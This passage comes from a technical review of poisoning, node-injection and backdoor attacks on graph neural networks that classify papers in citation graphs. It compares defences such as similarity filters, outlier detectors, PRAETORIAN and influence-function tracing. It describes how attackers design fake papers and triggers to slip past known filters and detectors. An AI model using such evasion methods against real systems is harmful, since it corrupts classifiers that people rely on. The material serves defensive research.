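An unlabelled fake can affect a GCN only through its edges, so these methods have a fair chance of stopping it. If its text has nothing to do with the labelled paper it cites, GCN-Jaccard should cut the citation and Pro-GNN should reduce its weight. If it cites papers on several unrelated topics, it links communities that are normally separate, which Pro-GNN's low-rank penalty discourages. The defender doesn't need to know the target in either case.

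Fake papers are harder to defend against when their citations look plausible. MimicLDT, the faster of Zhang's two remote attacks, makes its fake papers resemble the papers they are attached to. On Cora, GCN-Jaccard barely reduced the attack's success rate, even when the attacker hadn't prepared for the defence. GCN-SVD roughly halved the success rate of an unprepared attacker but gave no protection against a prepared one. Pro-GNN lowered it only modestly in both cases.

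Similarity filters have the same trouble with untargeted injection. *GANI* reports that its fake nodes lowered GCN-Jaccard's accuracy on Cora from 83.6% to 78.4%, while three other injection attacks left it above 81%. The test set no minimum distance between the fake nodes and the nodes they harmed.

A labelled fake with no citations gets past both simple filters. GCN-Jaccard has no edge to examine. In GCN-SVD, the fake's row in the matrix is all zeros, so it doesn't change the other papers' singular vectors, and its row in the approximation is also all zeros. The GCN then adds a link from each paper to itself, so the fake enters training with its features intact. If the genuine papers' aggregated features match those in the earlier two-label example, the target's score still falls from +0.10 to −0.127.

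Cutting a labelled fake's only citation can increase the damage. In one version of that example, the fake had features (0.7, 0.3) and cited an unlabelled paper with features (0.5, 0.5), so the average of the two was (0.6, 0.4). If a filter deletes the citation, the fake trains the model on (0.7, 0.3) with the wrong label, and the target's score drops further, to −0.151. To undo the damage, the defender has to remove the fake from training or correct its label, and none of these three methods does either.

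Pro-GNN's classification loss adds another problem, because it treats the fake's label as correct. With the clean model's weights, the fake's squared error is 1.21 with its citation and 1.44 without it, so the loss favours keeping the citation. It would favour an edge to a genuine paper on the wrong topic even more, since that would make the false label easier to fit. The other terms may outweigh this effect, but the labels don't help Pro-GNN detect the fake.

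### FocusedCleaner's search for victims

Zhu, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *FocusedCleaner*, set out to identify the poison itself as well as restore accuracy. They note that finding malicious edges can help a defender trace the fake or compromised accounts behind them. FocusedCleaner removes edges one at a time:

1. It trains a simplified GCN on the current graph.
2. It looks for victim nodes, meaning nodes whose edges the attacker has changed. One detector, ClassDiv, compares each node's features and predicted class with those of its neighbours. The alternative, LinkPred, looks for nodes with an improbable edge.
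3. Among the edges that touch a suspected victim, it deletes the one whose removal should most reduce a separate loss. This loss measures errors on validation papers, whose labels the defender knows, and includes a penalty for dissimilar neighbours. In later rounds it gives increasing weight to the model's own predictions for test papers.

The list of victims mainly narrows the search. At the default setting, ClassDiv starts by flagging 40% of all nodes, nearly 1,000 of the 2,485 papers in the version of Cora that Zhu and colleagues used. Their main detection figures are for edges and use the effective sanitation ratio, which is the number of adversarial edges deleted divided by the number of edges that are adversarial, deleted or both.

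The table gives this ratio for the ClassDiv version on Cora, against Zügner and Günnemann's attack. The last two columns are estimates from the ratio, assuming that FocusedCleaner deleted exactly 10% of the edges (its fixed budget) and that the attack only added edges (more than 99% of its changes were additions).

| Edges changed by the attack | Effective sanitation ratio | Adversarial edges found | Deleted edges that were adversarial |
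|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36.0% | about 82% | about 39% |
| 10% | 55.2% | about 75% | about 68% |
| 25% | 39.7% | about 43% | about 85% |

Against the smallest attack, FocusedCleaner found most of the adversarial edges but deleted more genuine edges than fake ones. Its deletions still improved accuracy when 25% of edges were changed, from 35.0% for a GCN on the poisoned graph to 66.0% on the cleaned one, compared with 58.8% for Pro-GNN. When the LinkPred detector alone picked the edges, the ratio was only 12.5% to 14.5%, compared with 29.2% to 49.0% for the full method with LinkPred.

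These attacks were untargeted, which suits FocusedCleaner. An attack that lowers accuracy everywhere raises the validation loss, and the method can use that loss to find the harmful edges. A remote attack on a single paper may barely affect the validation papers, so the loss would be of little use. The victim detector might do better, because a labelled paper with fakes attached counts as a victim however far it is from the target. But ClassDiv flags nodes that differ from their neighbours, and MimicLDT is designed to keep that difference small. FocusedCleaner also depends on correct validation labels. If the repository took them from authors' own topic tags, a fake paper's label could influence the cleaning.

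### Attackers who know the filter

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* provides the strongest evidence against these defences. It sorts 49 published defences into categories and tests seven popular ones, including GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and Pro-GNN. The researchers chose the seven before running any experiments, tuned each for robustness, and then gave the attacker full knowledge of the data, the model and the defence. The attacks changed edges in Cora-ML and Citeseer.

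The main measure tracks how performance declines as the attacker's budget grows. For global attacks, which target the whole test set, it is the area between the model's accuracy curve and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. For local attacks, which target one node at a time, it is the area under the curve for the share of targets still classified correctly. Scores were 40% lower on average under attacks designed for the defence than under attacks designed for an ordinary GCN. Almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN tuned in the same way.

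Breaking GCN-Jaccard took about half an hour, since the attacker only has to avoid edges that the filter would delete. Breaking GCN-SVD took about three days. The researchers worked out which new edges would survive the low-rank approximation, and found that connections to nodes with many neighbours worked especially well. Changing 2% of the edges in Cora-ML cut GCN-SVD's accuracy to below 24%.

The attack on Pro-GNN needed more adjustments. Edits that worked against one trained copy often failed against copies trained from different random initial weights, so the researchers planned the attack against several copies at once. They also left out the low-rank penalty while planning, because it slowed training and made gradients hard to compute, and restored it for the final test.

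Each local attack in this study has a single target. The most effective one tried every edge change at the target or one of its direct neighbours and kept the most damaging. For local poisoning, the researchers reused edits found with the model's weights fixed and then retrained the model. A search with fixed weights can't find effects that occur through training, which is the only way a distant injected node can affect the target. Some of the global attacks did differentiate through training, but they had no particular target.

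The 40% figure therefore does not measure remote injection, and none of the attacks added nodes. But the trick that beat GCN-Jaccard should also work for remote injection, because an attacker who writes a fake paper and chooses its citations can satisfy a known similarity rule anywhere in the graph.

### Can a defence bring the fake closer?

Some methods add edges as well as remove them. If a defence links papers with similar text, an attacker could write a fake paper that resembles a distant target, and the defence might then link the two. This is an inference from how such methods work. Jin and colleagues, who tested Pro-GNN, and Zhu and colleagues, who tested FocusedCleaner, changed only edges between existing nodes, so their results can't confirm it or rule it out.

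SimP-GCN, one of the models Zhu and colleagues used for comparison, is the clearest candidate. It builds a second graph that links each node to those with the most similar features, and uses it alongside the observed graph. This can help when an attack changes edges. After the MinMax attack changed 25% of the edges in Cora, SimP-GCN's accuracy was 73.4%, compared with 58.6% for a GCN.

Suppose the target has features (0.4, 0.6) and its only neighbour has (0.8, 0.2). Their average, (0.6, 0.4), gives the target its usual score of +0.10. The attacker uploads a paper with features (0.2, 0.8), no label and no citations. An ordinary GNN's prediction for the target would not change. But the fake paper's cosine similarity with the target is 0.94, while the genuine neighbour's is 0.74. A defence that links each paper to its closest match could therefore connect the fake to the target. The target's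 average would then become (0.47, 0.53) and its score would fall to −0.03, even with the model's weights unchanged.

The effect would probably be smaller in practice, because SimP-GCN balances the two graphs and many real nodes may resemble the target. A perfect copy of the target would also do little, since averaging in the target's own features again only dilutes those of its neighbours. The attacker therefore needs a fake that is similar enough to the target to get the edge but different enough to change the result. The new edge would also make the fake a neighbour of the target, so a defender who inspected the learned graph could find it.

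Pro-GNN seems less exposed, because similar text alone would not be enough to create an edge. In the simplified version above, the closeness, sparsity and smoothness terms never create one, even between identical papers. The low-rank step can add edges between papers with similar citation patterns, and the classification loss can favour new edges that make labels easier to fit. An attacker could try to exploit either.

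Adding edges can also leave the original poison in place. Zhu and colleagues tested GASOLINE, which adds or deletes edges to improve accuracy, on a poisoned version of Cora. GASOLINE removed none of the adversarial edges, and accuracy reached 62.3%. When they restricted it to deletions, its effective sanitation ratio rose from zero to 27.7% and accuracy rose to 74.1%.

### Newer features and training schedules

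Language models could improve edge cleaning by giving it better features to compare. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* pairs each of eight language-model feature extractors with each of three GNNs. The table compares a GCN using older word-based features with the best GCN using language-model features. Nettack made five edits per target, and Zügner and Günnemann's untargeted attack, Mettack, changed 20% of all edges. The product and arXiv graphs are samples of larger datasets.

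| Accuracy after poisoning | Cora | Pubmed | Products | arXiv papers from 2023 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack, word-based features | 58.2% | 70.9% | 75.1% | 56.4% |
| Nettack, best language-model features | 67.6% | 84.8% | 85.8% | 67.5% |
| Mettack, word-based features | 74.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% | 51.0% |
| Mettack, best language-model features | 80.6% | 84.9% | 84.3% | 71.3% |

Much of the advantage existed before the attack. On the arXiv papers, the gap was about 17 points on clean data and 20 points after Mettack. The gain also depends on the feature extractor. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, Nettack reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora by 31.9% of its clean value, compared with 32.0% with word-based features.

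The study also reports that a defence that cleans the graph using language-model features substantially improved robustness. As with GNNGuard, better features should help less against a fake paper that is about the same subject as the paper it cites, and they cannot correct a false label.

The text feature extractors may also give poison another way into training, because some of them, including the two most robust, fine-tune a language model on the dataset before the GNN uses its output. When the researchers combined Mettack with rewritten training texts on Pubmed, accuracy with one of these two, E5-Large, fell from 84.7% under Mettack alone to 77.1%. With word-based features, it fell only from 74.1% to 73.4%. If fine-tuning also uses the topic labels, a labelled fake could distort the features of every paper before the GNN starts training. The researchers rewrote the text of existing papers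 and added no fakes, so this remains untested.

A cheaper approach changes the training schedule. In 2026 Ai, Zhu and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of GNNs against Structural Attacks*, split what a model can learn about the labels $Y$ into two parts:

$$I((X, A); Y) = I(X; Y) + I(A; Y \mid X)$$

The information in a citation graph has two parts, the information in the papers' features $X$ and what the edges $A$ add to it. An attacker who changes only edges can reduce only the second part. One of two proposed methods therefore trains on the features first and then fine-tunes with the edges, while the other introduces the edges progressively. On Cora, with 20% of edges changed, these methods raised GCN-Jaccard's accuracy from 75.2% to 80.0% and 81.2%, respectively. They also add little or no training time, whereas Pro-GNN trained at about a ninth of an ordinary GCN's speed.

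Injecting a labelled node breaks the assumption behind this split, because the node brings its own features and label. A model trained on features first would learn the false label before using any edges. An unlabelled fake node can't affect that first stage, so the schedule might weaken an attack like MimicLDT, but Ai and colleagues considered only attackers who change edges.

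## Finding injected nodes as statistical outliers

Robust aggregation and structure learning work on edges, so they miss a labelled fake paper that cites nothing. An outlier detector instead scores each node, here a paper in the repository, by how unusual it is, and the defender reviews or removes the papers with the highest scores.

The detector doesn't need the target's identity, because a fake paper's score is the same whichever paper the attacker targets. Placing the fake far from its target therefore doesn't by itself protect it from detection. Distance may still help indirectly if it lets the attacker make the fake look more normal.

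### What a detector can score

The simplest outlier scores use only node features. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* measures how far a node's features are from those of the most similar genuine node. An isolation forest, another common method, splits the data at random values of random features and rates a node as more unusual the fewer splits it takes to separate it from the rest.

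Other scores use the graph. A paper may have an odd number of citations, or cite papers that it doesn't resemble. A graph autoencoder combines these clues. It compresses each node's features and edges into a short code, tries to rebuild them from the code, and does this badly for nodes unlike the majority. DOMINANT, a widely used one, scores node $i$ by

$$(1 - \eta)\,\lVert a_i - \hat{a}_i \rVert + \eta\,\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert$$

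where $a_i$ is the node's row in the matrix of edges, $x_i$ its features, the hats mark the rebuilt versions and $\eta$ sets the balance between the two errors. For labelled papers the defender can also check whether the label fits the text.

The earlier finding that standard detectors caught at least 91% of one attack's fake nodes came from five detectors, including an isolation forest and an autoencoder. *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs* also reports that this attack, G-NIA, caused about 99% of its targets to be misclassified on a sample of ogbn-products, a network of Amazon products. After the detectors filtered the graph, the rate was 21% to 25%, no higher than without an attack.

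### Why injected nodes tend to stand out

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, explain why fakes of this kind are so conspicuous. They measure a node's homophily by comparing its features with a weighted sum of its neighbours' features:

$$h_u = \cos\Big(x_u,\ \sum_{j \in N(u)} \frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}}\Big)$$

Their argument starts from an attacker who can add an edge between two existing nodes, $u$ and $v$. An attacker who can only inject nodes can link a new node to both and choose its features so that $u$'s prediction changes by the same amount. The injecting attacker can then adjust those features further, so injection is at least as damaging as adding edges when there is no defence.

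Each adjustment that increases the damage also moves the fake node's features roughly away from those of other nodes in $u$'s true class, because it follows the direction that most lowers the model's confidence in that class. Chen and colleagues prove, for a linear model, that the cosine similarity between the fake node and its target never rises as these adjustments are made. In an idealised graph where a node's class fixes its features, injection becomes a weaker attack than adding edges if a filter cuts every edge whose two nodes are less similar than those joined by genuine edges.

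Their remedy for the attacker is to add a reward for blending in. The attacker minimises

$$L_{\text{atk}} - \lambda\, \frac{1}{|V_i|} \sum_{u \in V_i} h_u$$

where $L_{\text{atk}}$ is low when the attack does well, $V_i$ is the set of injected nodes and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about hiding. The table shows accuracy under attack for the best of several defences that filter by similarity, first without this reward and then with it.

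| Attack | Cora | Amazon Computers | ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 93.2% | 70.8% |
| PGD | 83.1% → 52.6% | 84.9% → 79.3% | 68.2% → 55.4% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% → 57.0% | 88.3% → 74.8% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| AGIA | 83.4% → 47.2% | 85.2% → 75.1% | 68.1% → 59.3% |
| None, model ignores edges | 61.8% | 84.1% | 52.5% |

On Cora, the filters stop nearly all the damage from attacks without the reward, but when the reward is added, all three attacks make the defended model perform worse than a model that ignores edges. The reward also makes the attacks slightly less harmful to an undefended GCN. *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective* (2025) also criticizes this trade-off, and tries to avoid it by starting each fake node from its victim's own features and limiting how far they can change.

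Injected nodes that pass a homophily check may still be caught by a general outlier detector. In the camouflage experiments on ogbn-products, the homophily reward made PGD slightly less successful after filtering, but on ogbn-arxiv it raised the misclassification rate from about 30%, the same as with no attack, to more than 50%.

All these attacks happen after training, so the injected nodes had to send harmful messages to their targets, which made them conspicuous. Nodes injected far from the target in a poisoning attack don't have to do this.

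### Attacks built to pass the checks

*GANI*, the untargeted poisoning attack from earlier sections, was an early attempt to make fake nodes less obvious. Many attacks at the time gave every fake node the same number of edges. GANI instead copies the number from a random genuine node, capped at twice the average. It then picks a random class and gives the fake node that class's most common features.

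*GANI* supports its claim that the attack is hard to notice with plots of the degree distribution and the features, which look similar before and after the attack. But such plots could easily miss two weaknesses. By GANI's formula, all fake nodes assigned to the same class get identical features unless the attacker adds some randomness. Adding 5% more nodes to the version of Cora used there produces about 124 fake nodes across seven classes, or roughly 18 identical nodes per class. GANI also never links a fake node to a node of the class it imitates, in order to reduce homophily. In that version of Cora, 88% of a node's neighbours share its label on average. A search for duplicates or a check on neighbours' classes would probably find many of the fake nodes, but the experiments include neither.

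*JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) disguises its fake nodes much better. It trains a generator to produce them one at a time under two constraints. The first keeps a fake's features close to those of well-connected genuine nodes near the target. As written, the penalty is the squared distance to the nearest of these reference nodes, before some smoothing. The second constrains structure by training a separate network to tell altered parts of the graph from genuine ones, while the generator learns to produce structures that this network can't distinguish. JANUS also favours links to the target's existing neighbours, which form ordinary-looking triangles.

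On ogbn-products, an isolation forest had an AUC of 0.48 against JANUS and 0.90 against TDGIA with the homophily reward. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake node scores as more unusual than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. JANUS was also a stronger attack than plain TDGIA on Citeseer. With one fake node and one edge per target, the classifier mislabeled 66.9% of targets under JANUS and 44.2% under plain TDGIA, compared with 25.1% with no attack.

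Removing either constraint made JANUS less successful even against an undefended GCN, which seems to contradict the trade-off that Chen and colleagues found. Perhaps the constraints help the generator search a very large space. The AUC comes from one detector on one dataset. JANUS also attacks after training and places its fake nodes beside their targets.

Some evidence suggests that fake nodes injected for poisoning can also pass a homophily check. *Devil's Hand* (2025) studies fake accounts in locally private graph learning, where users add noise to their own data before a server trains on it. The attack did not significantly change homophily on any dataset. *Trust-But-Verify* (2026) describes defences against this kind of poisoning as largely underexplored. In its threat model, the fakes link directly to their victims, so it also doesn't show what happens when they are far from the target.

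### Does distance make it easier to look normal?

An injected node that attacks through message passing has to be near the target and differ from it, but a labelled node that attacks through training can be anywhere in the graph. If the attacker wants a networks paper classified as Logic, the injected node can be an ordinary networks paper that cites other networks papers but is labelled Logic. Its label is wrong, but its features, degree and homophily can all be normal.

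An unlabelled fake has less freedom, because it has to change how some labelled paper looks to the model. Suppose a labelled Logic paper has features (0, 1), as does its one genuine neighbour, and the target's aggregated features are (0.6, 0.4). The attacker wants the Logic paper's average to match the target's. With four identical fakes attached to it, each fake needs features (0.9, 0.1):

$$\frac{2 \times (0, 1) + 4 \times (0.9, 0.1)}{6} = (0.6, 0.4)$$

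The cosine similarity between each fake and the Logic paper is only 0.11. With eight fakes it rises to 0.32, because each fake has to contribute less to the attack. The attacker can therefore make the fakes look more natural by uploading more of them, but doing so is also more likely to attract attention.

But suppose the four fakes also cite one another. Using plain averages of the neighbours' features, each fake has a homophily of 0.94, since most of its neighbours are other fakes, while the genuine Logic paper's homophily falls from 1 to 0.36. A detector based on this score would flag the genuine paper and pass the fakes. Removing that paper from training would still make the fakes harmless if they reach no other labelled paper, but would lose a good label. A defender who first checked the flagged paper's neighbours could remove the fakes and keep the label.

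MimicLDT, the remote attack in Zhang's thesis, should produce a milder version of this pattern because it rewards each fake node for resembling the paper it is attached to. Zhang's five defences didn't include an outlier detector, so we can only infer how easily one would find these nodes.

### Checking labels against text

When an injected node has a false label, the label is the obvious thing to check, because the damage in the earlier linear example grew with the gap between the label and the clean model's score.

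But the defender has only the poisoned model, which was trained on the fake node. If an attacker adds a copy of paper $a$ with the wrong label to the example with two genuine labels, training gives the weights (0, −0.5), and the original and the copy both score zero. Each is exactly 1 away from its label, so the defender can't tell from the model's errors which one is fake.

More genuine labels make the check far more useful. With 20 copies each of $a$ and $b$, the attacker needs five mislabelled copies of $a$ to flip the target. After training, the error is 1.58 for each fake and 0.42 for each genuine copy of $a$. The attacker can make the fakes harder to detect by using eight copies of the target instead, whose errors are only 0.99. A genuine paper equally close to both topics would also have an error of about 1, so the defender would have trouble telling an attack from an interdisciplinary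 paper.

MimicLDT uses no false labels, but the aggregated features of its poisoned Logic papers don't fit their labels, even though the text does. Comparing a text-only model's predictions with a GNN's on every labelled paper might expose this mismatch, and would point to the neighbours as the cause. But genuine papers that cite across topics would show the same mismatch, and nobody seems to have tried this comparison on remote attacks.

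### What backdoor detection adds

The best evidence on detecting fake nodes present during training comes from research on backdoor attacks. In these attacks, the attacker attaches a trigger, which is a small group of fake nodes, to each of several training nodes and usually changes those nodes' labels to a chosen class. Later, the attacker attaches a trigger to any node they want the model to misclassify.

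Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*, found that the triggers of two leading attacks, GTA and UGBA, lay far outside the range of normal features. Extreme features are easy for a model to memorise, so an attack with no constraint tends to produce them. UGBA requires its triggers to have a high cosine similarity to the nodes they are attached to, but cosine similarity ignores the length of the vectors. For example, (0.6, 0.8) and (60, 80) have a similarity of 1. If a normal node had the first vector and its trigger had the second, a filter such as GNNGuard would pass the trigger, while most outlier detectors would flag it.

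Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained DOMINANT on the poisoned graph and removed the 3% of nodes with the highest reconstruction error. This cut the success rates of the GTA and UGBA attacks to zero on all four datasets. Their own attack, DPGBA, trains its trigger generator against a detector, using only typical genuine nodes as examples of normal nodes. DPGBA kept a success rate above 90% against DOMINANT and five other graph outlier detectors.

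These results apply only partly to remote poisoning attacks, which add nothing at test time, because Zhang, Lin and colleagues also removed outliers at test time, when the attacker has to attach a fresh trigger to the victim. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, ran a version that used the detector only during training. The table gives attack success rates on Pubmed.

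| Attack | Zhang, Lin and colleagues: no defence → outliers removed in training and at test time | Yang and colleagues: no defence → outliers removed in training only |
|---|---|---|
| GTA | 88.1% → 0% | 94.5% → 94.9% |
| UGBA | 92.5% → 0% | 91.8% → 52.3% |
| DPGBA | 92.6% → 91.8% | 95.2% → 92.8% |

The two studies tuned their attacks separately, so the columns aren't a controlled comparison. Still, much of the defense's apparent success on Pubmed probably came from catching the trigger at test time. On the two larger datasets, ogbn-arxiv and Flickr, removing outliers only during training did cut GTA's attack success to zero and UGBA's to below 2%.

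A backdoor doesn't need false labels either. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) describes an attack that attaches triggers only to training nodes already in the chosen class and leaves their labels unchanged, so checking labels against text would find no false labels. Three older attacks did much worse when adapted to this rule. The best of them succeeded 71% of the time on Pubmed with 100 nodes to poison. The new attack improves on them by choosing nodes that are hard for a clean model to classify and by training the triggers to dominate the model's prediction.

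### Looking for groups and for influence

PRAETORIAN, the defence that Yang and colleagues propose, starts from the idea that a trigger must influence its victim enough to change the prediction, rather than assuming that injected nodes look strange. The attacker can spread this influence over many injected nodes that act together or concentrate it in a few, and PRAETORIAN has a score for each case.

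The first score hides a node's features and asks an autoencoder to rebuild them from the surrounding nodes. An ordinary outlier detector flags nodes that are hard to rebuild. PRAETORIAN treats nodes that are unusually easy to rebuild as suspicious, because trigger nodes tend to follow a distinctive pattern that their companions give away. The second score masks a node's features and measures how much the model's predictions change for its immediate neighbours:

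$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \Big( \mathrm{KL}(p_j \,\Vert\, \bar{p}_j) + \mathrm{JS}(p_j \,\Vert\, \bar{p}_j) \Big)$$

Here $p_j$ is the prediction for neighbour $j$ before the masking, and $\bar{p}_j$ is the prediction after it. KL and JS are two standard measures of the difference between probability distributions.

PRAETORIAN combines the scores, spreads them from suspected triggers to neighboring training nodes, and looks for a gap between normal and suspicious values. It keeps a group of suspected victims only if at least five share a label, then searches around them for trigger nodes. Across four attacks and four datasets, 98.6% of the nodes it flagged as triggers were injected, and it found 91.2% of all trigger nodes. The average attack success rate fell from 85.0% to 0.55%.

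When Yang and colleagues deleted the flagged nodes and retrained the model normally, attacks still succeeded 66% of the time on average, so the full defence also trains the model to stop associating those nodes with the attacker's class. Attackers can make detection much harder by using a single injected node per victim and choosing victims that already have the right label. PRAETORIAN found only 26% of the injected nodes in one such attack with ten victims, although the attack succeeded just 18% of the time.

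The premise about influence doesn't hold for a remote target, which never receives a message from the fake, but it does hold in a way for the labelled papers that an unlabelled fake has to change. MimicLDT's fakes work in groups, strongly affect the papers they are attached to, and on Cora use up to 17 labelled papers that all carry the attacker's chosen label. PRAETORIAN could plausibly find these fakes without knowing the target. An attacker who needed fewer than five labelled papers would fall below PRAETORIAN's minimum group size.

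A fake node that has a label but no citations would almost certainly escape detection by either score, because it has no neighbours whose predictions could change or from which the autoencoder could rebuild its features. Measuring its effect on the model's weights requires different tools, which the next section covers.

### Five fakes among 20,000 papers

Even a good score runs into trouble when fakes are rare. Suppose a repository of 20,000 papers contains five fakes, and a detector catches 90% of fakes with a false positive rate of 1%. On average it catches 4.5 fakes and also flags about 200 genuine papers. Its precision is

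$$\frac{0.9 \times 5}{0.9 \times 5 + 0.01 \times 19{,}995} \approx 2.2\%$$

A moderator would have to read about 45 flagged papers for each fake. For half the flagged papers to be fake, the detector would need a false positive rate of about one in 4,400.

Published tests usually involve many more fakes. The table applies the same two rates to the numbers from earlier experiments.

| Setting | Fakes | Genuine nodes | Fakes caught | False alarms | Precision |
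|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five fakes in a repository | 5 | 19,995 | 4.5 | 200 | 2% |
| MimicLDT on ogbn-arxiv | 1,800 | 169,343 | 1,620 | 1,693 | 49% |
| MimicLDT on Cora | 68 | 2,708 | 61 | 27 | 69% |
| Camouflage tests on ogbn-products | 2,099 | 10,494 | 1,889 | 105 | 95% |

A detector that seems excellent in the last setting could be nearly useless in the first. The table also shows a drawback of attacking from a distance. If a remote attack needs dozens of fake nodes where a nearby one needs two, the defender has a better chance of detecting it.

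The defender can improve the precision further by checking fewer papers. An unlabelled fake has to be close to a labelled paper to affect a two-layer model's training, which on Pubmed leaves at most about 3,700 papers to check. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, checking only those papers would reduce the false alarms from 200 to 37 and raise the precision to 11%. If the fakes carry labels, the defender only needs to check the labelled papers. With 60 genuine labels and five false ones, the expected number of false alarms is below one, and the precision is 88%.

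The harm from false alarms depends on what the defender does with the flagged papers. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues removed the top 3% on Pubmed, they discarded about 480 nodes, of which at most 120 were triggers, and accuracy on clean nodes hardly changed. A repository could likewise leave 200 genuine papers out of training with little effect on accuracy, but it couldn't reasonably accuse their authors of fraud.

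## Tracing a prediction back to the training nodes behind it

A fake paper can look ordinary enough to pass an outlier detector and still make the model give the target the wrong topic. A defender who already doubts that prediction can search for the papers it depends on, whether or not they look odd. Influence functions estimate how much each training paper affects a prediction through the model's weights. A remote fake can affect the target only through the weights, so distance doesn't hide it from this search.

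### The leave-one-out question

The defender can directly measure how a labelled paper affects the target's score by deleting the paper, retraining the model and comparing the scores. Doing this for every labelled paper in Cora, including one labelled fake, takes 141 training runs, and averaging out the effect of random initial weights takes several times as many. An influence function estimates this change from the trained model, without retraining.

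At the end of training, the gradients of all the terms in the loss cancel out. Deleting paper $x$ upsets this balance, and the weights have to shift until the remaining gradients cancel again. With $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, also called the Hessian, the shift is approximately

$$\theta_{-x} - \theta \approx H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_x, y_x)$$

Multiplying by the gradient of the target's score $s_t$ gives the estimated change in that score:

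$$\Delta s_t \approx \nabla s_t^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z_x, y_x)$$

A paper has a large influence if the model fits its label badly and fitting it better would also move the target's score. The slowest part to compute, $H^{-1} \nabla s_t$, is the same for every paper, so the defender can compute it once per target and then needs only one gradient and one dot product for each labelled paper.

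### Removing papers from the ridge example

In the earlier ridge regression example, a fake with the target's features and the wrong label moved the target's score from +0.100 to −0.127. The table shows what happens when the defender deletes each of the three labelled papers in turn.

| Paper deleted | Target's score after retraining | Actual change | Influence estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ (genuine, label +1) | −0.444 | −0.317 | −0.181 |
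| $b$ (genuine, label −1) | −0.030 | +0.097 | +0.052 |
| Fake (label −1) | +0.100 | +0.227 | +0.180 |

Only deleting the fake paper restores the target's correct topic. But deleting $a$, which is genuine and the only paper supporting the correct topic, causes the largest change. A defender who ranked papers by the size of the change would therefore investigate $a$ first.

The ranking should instead use each paper's support for the predicted class. The prediction here is −1, so a paper's support is how much the score rises when it is removed. This ranks the fake first, $b$ second and $a$ last.

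Genuine papers will also rank high, especially those that resemble the target and carry the predicted label, because a good model should rely on them. The figures in the table would be the same if the third paper were genuine and correctly labelled. A prediction that flips after a deletion doesn't prove an attack either, since deleting enough supporting papers can overturn a correct prediction. The defender still has to read the listed papers and judge which are fake.

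All the influence estimates are too small because the formula assumes each paper is a tiny part of the training data, but here each is a third of it. The estimates still have the right signs and correctly predict that only deleting the fake paper would flip the topic.

### Deleting a node also changes its neighbours

The formula above covers a labelled paper with no citations. In a graph, deleting a paper also deletes its edges, which changes what nearby labelled papers receive through message passing. Chen and colleagues' formula, given earlier, includes both effects. An unlabelled fake acts only through its neighbours, so a defender who ranks only labelled papers can't find it.

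In the previous section's attack, four unlabelled fakes made a labelled Logic paper's average match the target's. If Logic is topic −1 and the only other labelled paper is $a$, the defender would see the target get a score of −0.030 after training. Without the fakes, the score would be +0.100.

| Deleted | Target's score after retraining |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.030 |
| One fake | −0.024 |
| Two fakes | −0.010 |
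| Three fakes | +0.023 |
| All four fakes | +0.100 |
| The genuine Logic paper | +0.300 |

Tracing ranks the genuine Logic paper far above everything else, while each fake appears almost harmless. MimicLDT, Zhang's faster remote attack, exploits genuine papers in this way, so tracing would probably lead to those papers first. A defender could treat a high-ranking labelled paper as a clue and then test its unlabelled neighbours in groups.

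Labelled fakes can also share an effect. With two copies of the original ridge fake, the target's score is −0.276. Deleting either copy raises it only to −0.127, while deleting both restores it to +0.100. Adding the two copies' influence estimates doesn't solve the problem, because the sum predicts a score of −0.029 after both deletions, which still puts the target in the wrong topic. Deleting the top-ranked paper, retraining and ranking again would work here, but each deletion requires a new training run.

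*A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, a 2021 paper on backdoors in ordinary neural networks, estimates the influence of every training example on every other and searches for a group whose members all strongly influence one another. This method might detect several labelled fake nodes that reinforce the same false pattern. It would need changes to cover unlabelled fakes, because they have no loss of their own.

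### How closely the estimates match retraining

Chen and colleagues deleted labelled nodes and edges from Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, retrained a simple graph convolution model each time, and compared the actual change in loss with their estimate of it. The two had rank correlations between 0.85 and 0.98. This model's loss is convex, so training has a single best solution, as the derivation assumes. They also proved an upper bound on the estimate's error for edge and node deletions. The bound tightens as the penalty on large weights grows, and loosens when a deletion changes other nodes' representations more.

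Their node tests deleted only labelled nodes. The edge tests are more relevant to unlabelled injected nodes, because cutting all of an unlabelled node's edges has the same effect on training as deleting it.

The simple model's rankings also helped identify which training nodes mattered to an ordinary GCN. When Chen and colleagues deleted the 10% of Cora's training nodes that the simple model rated most helpful, the GCN's accuracy fell from 81.1% to 59.8%. Deleting 10% at random left it at 80.3%. The gap was much smaller on Pubmed, where accuracy was 77.2% after deleting the top-rated nodes and 79.6% after deleting nodes at random.

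Kumar and Hemachandra (2025), in *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs*, checked the estimates by retraining from scratch. The correlation between estimated and actual changes in validation loss was 0.83 for single nodes and between 0.75 and 0.77 for groups of 2 to 200 nodes. Their standard model was a GCN with one hidden layer. They estimated each group's effect by adding up the estimates for its nodes, and the correlations suggest that this introduced only moderate error on average. But they chose the groups at random, and an attacker's injected nodes are likely to overlap much more in their effects.

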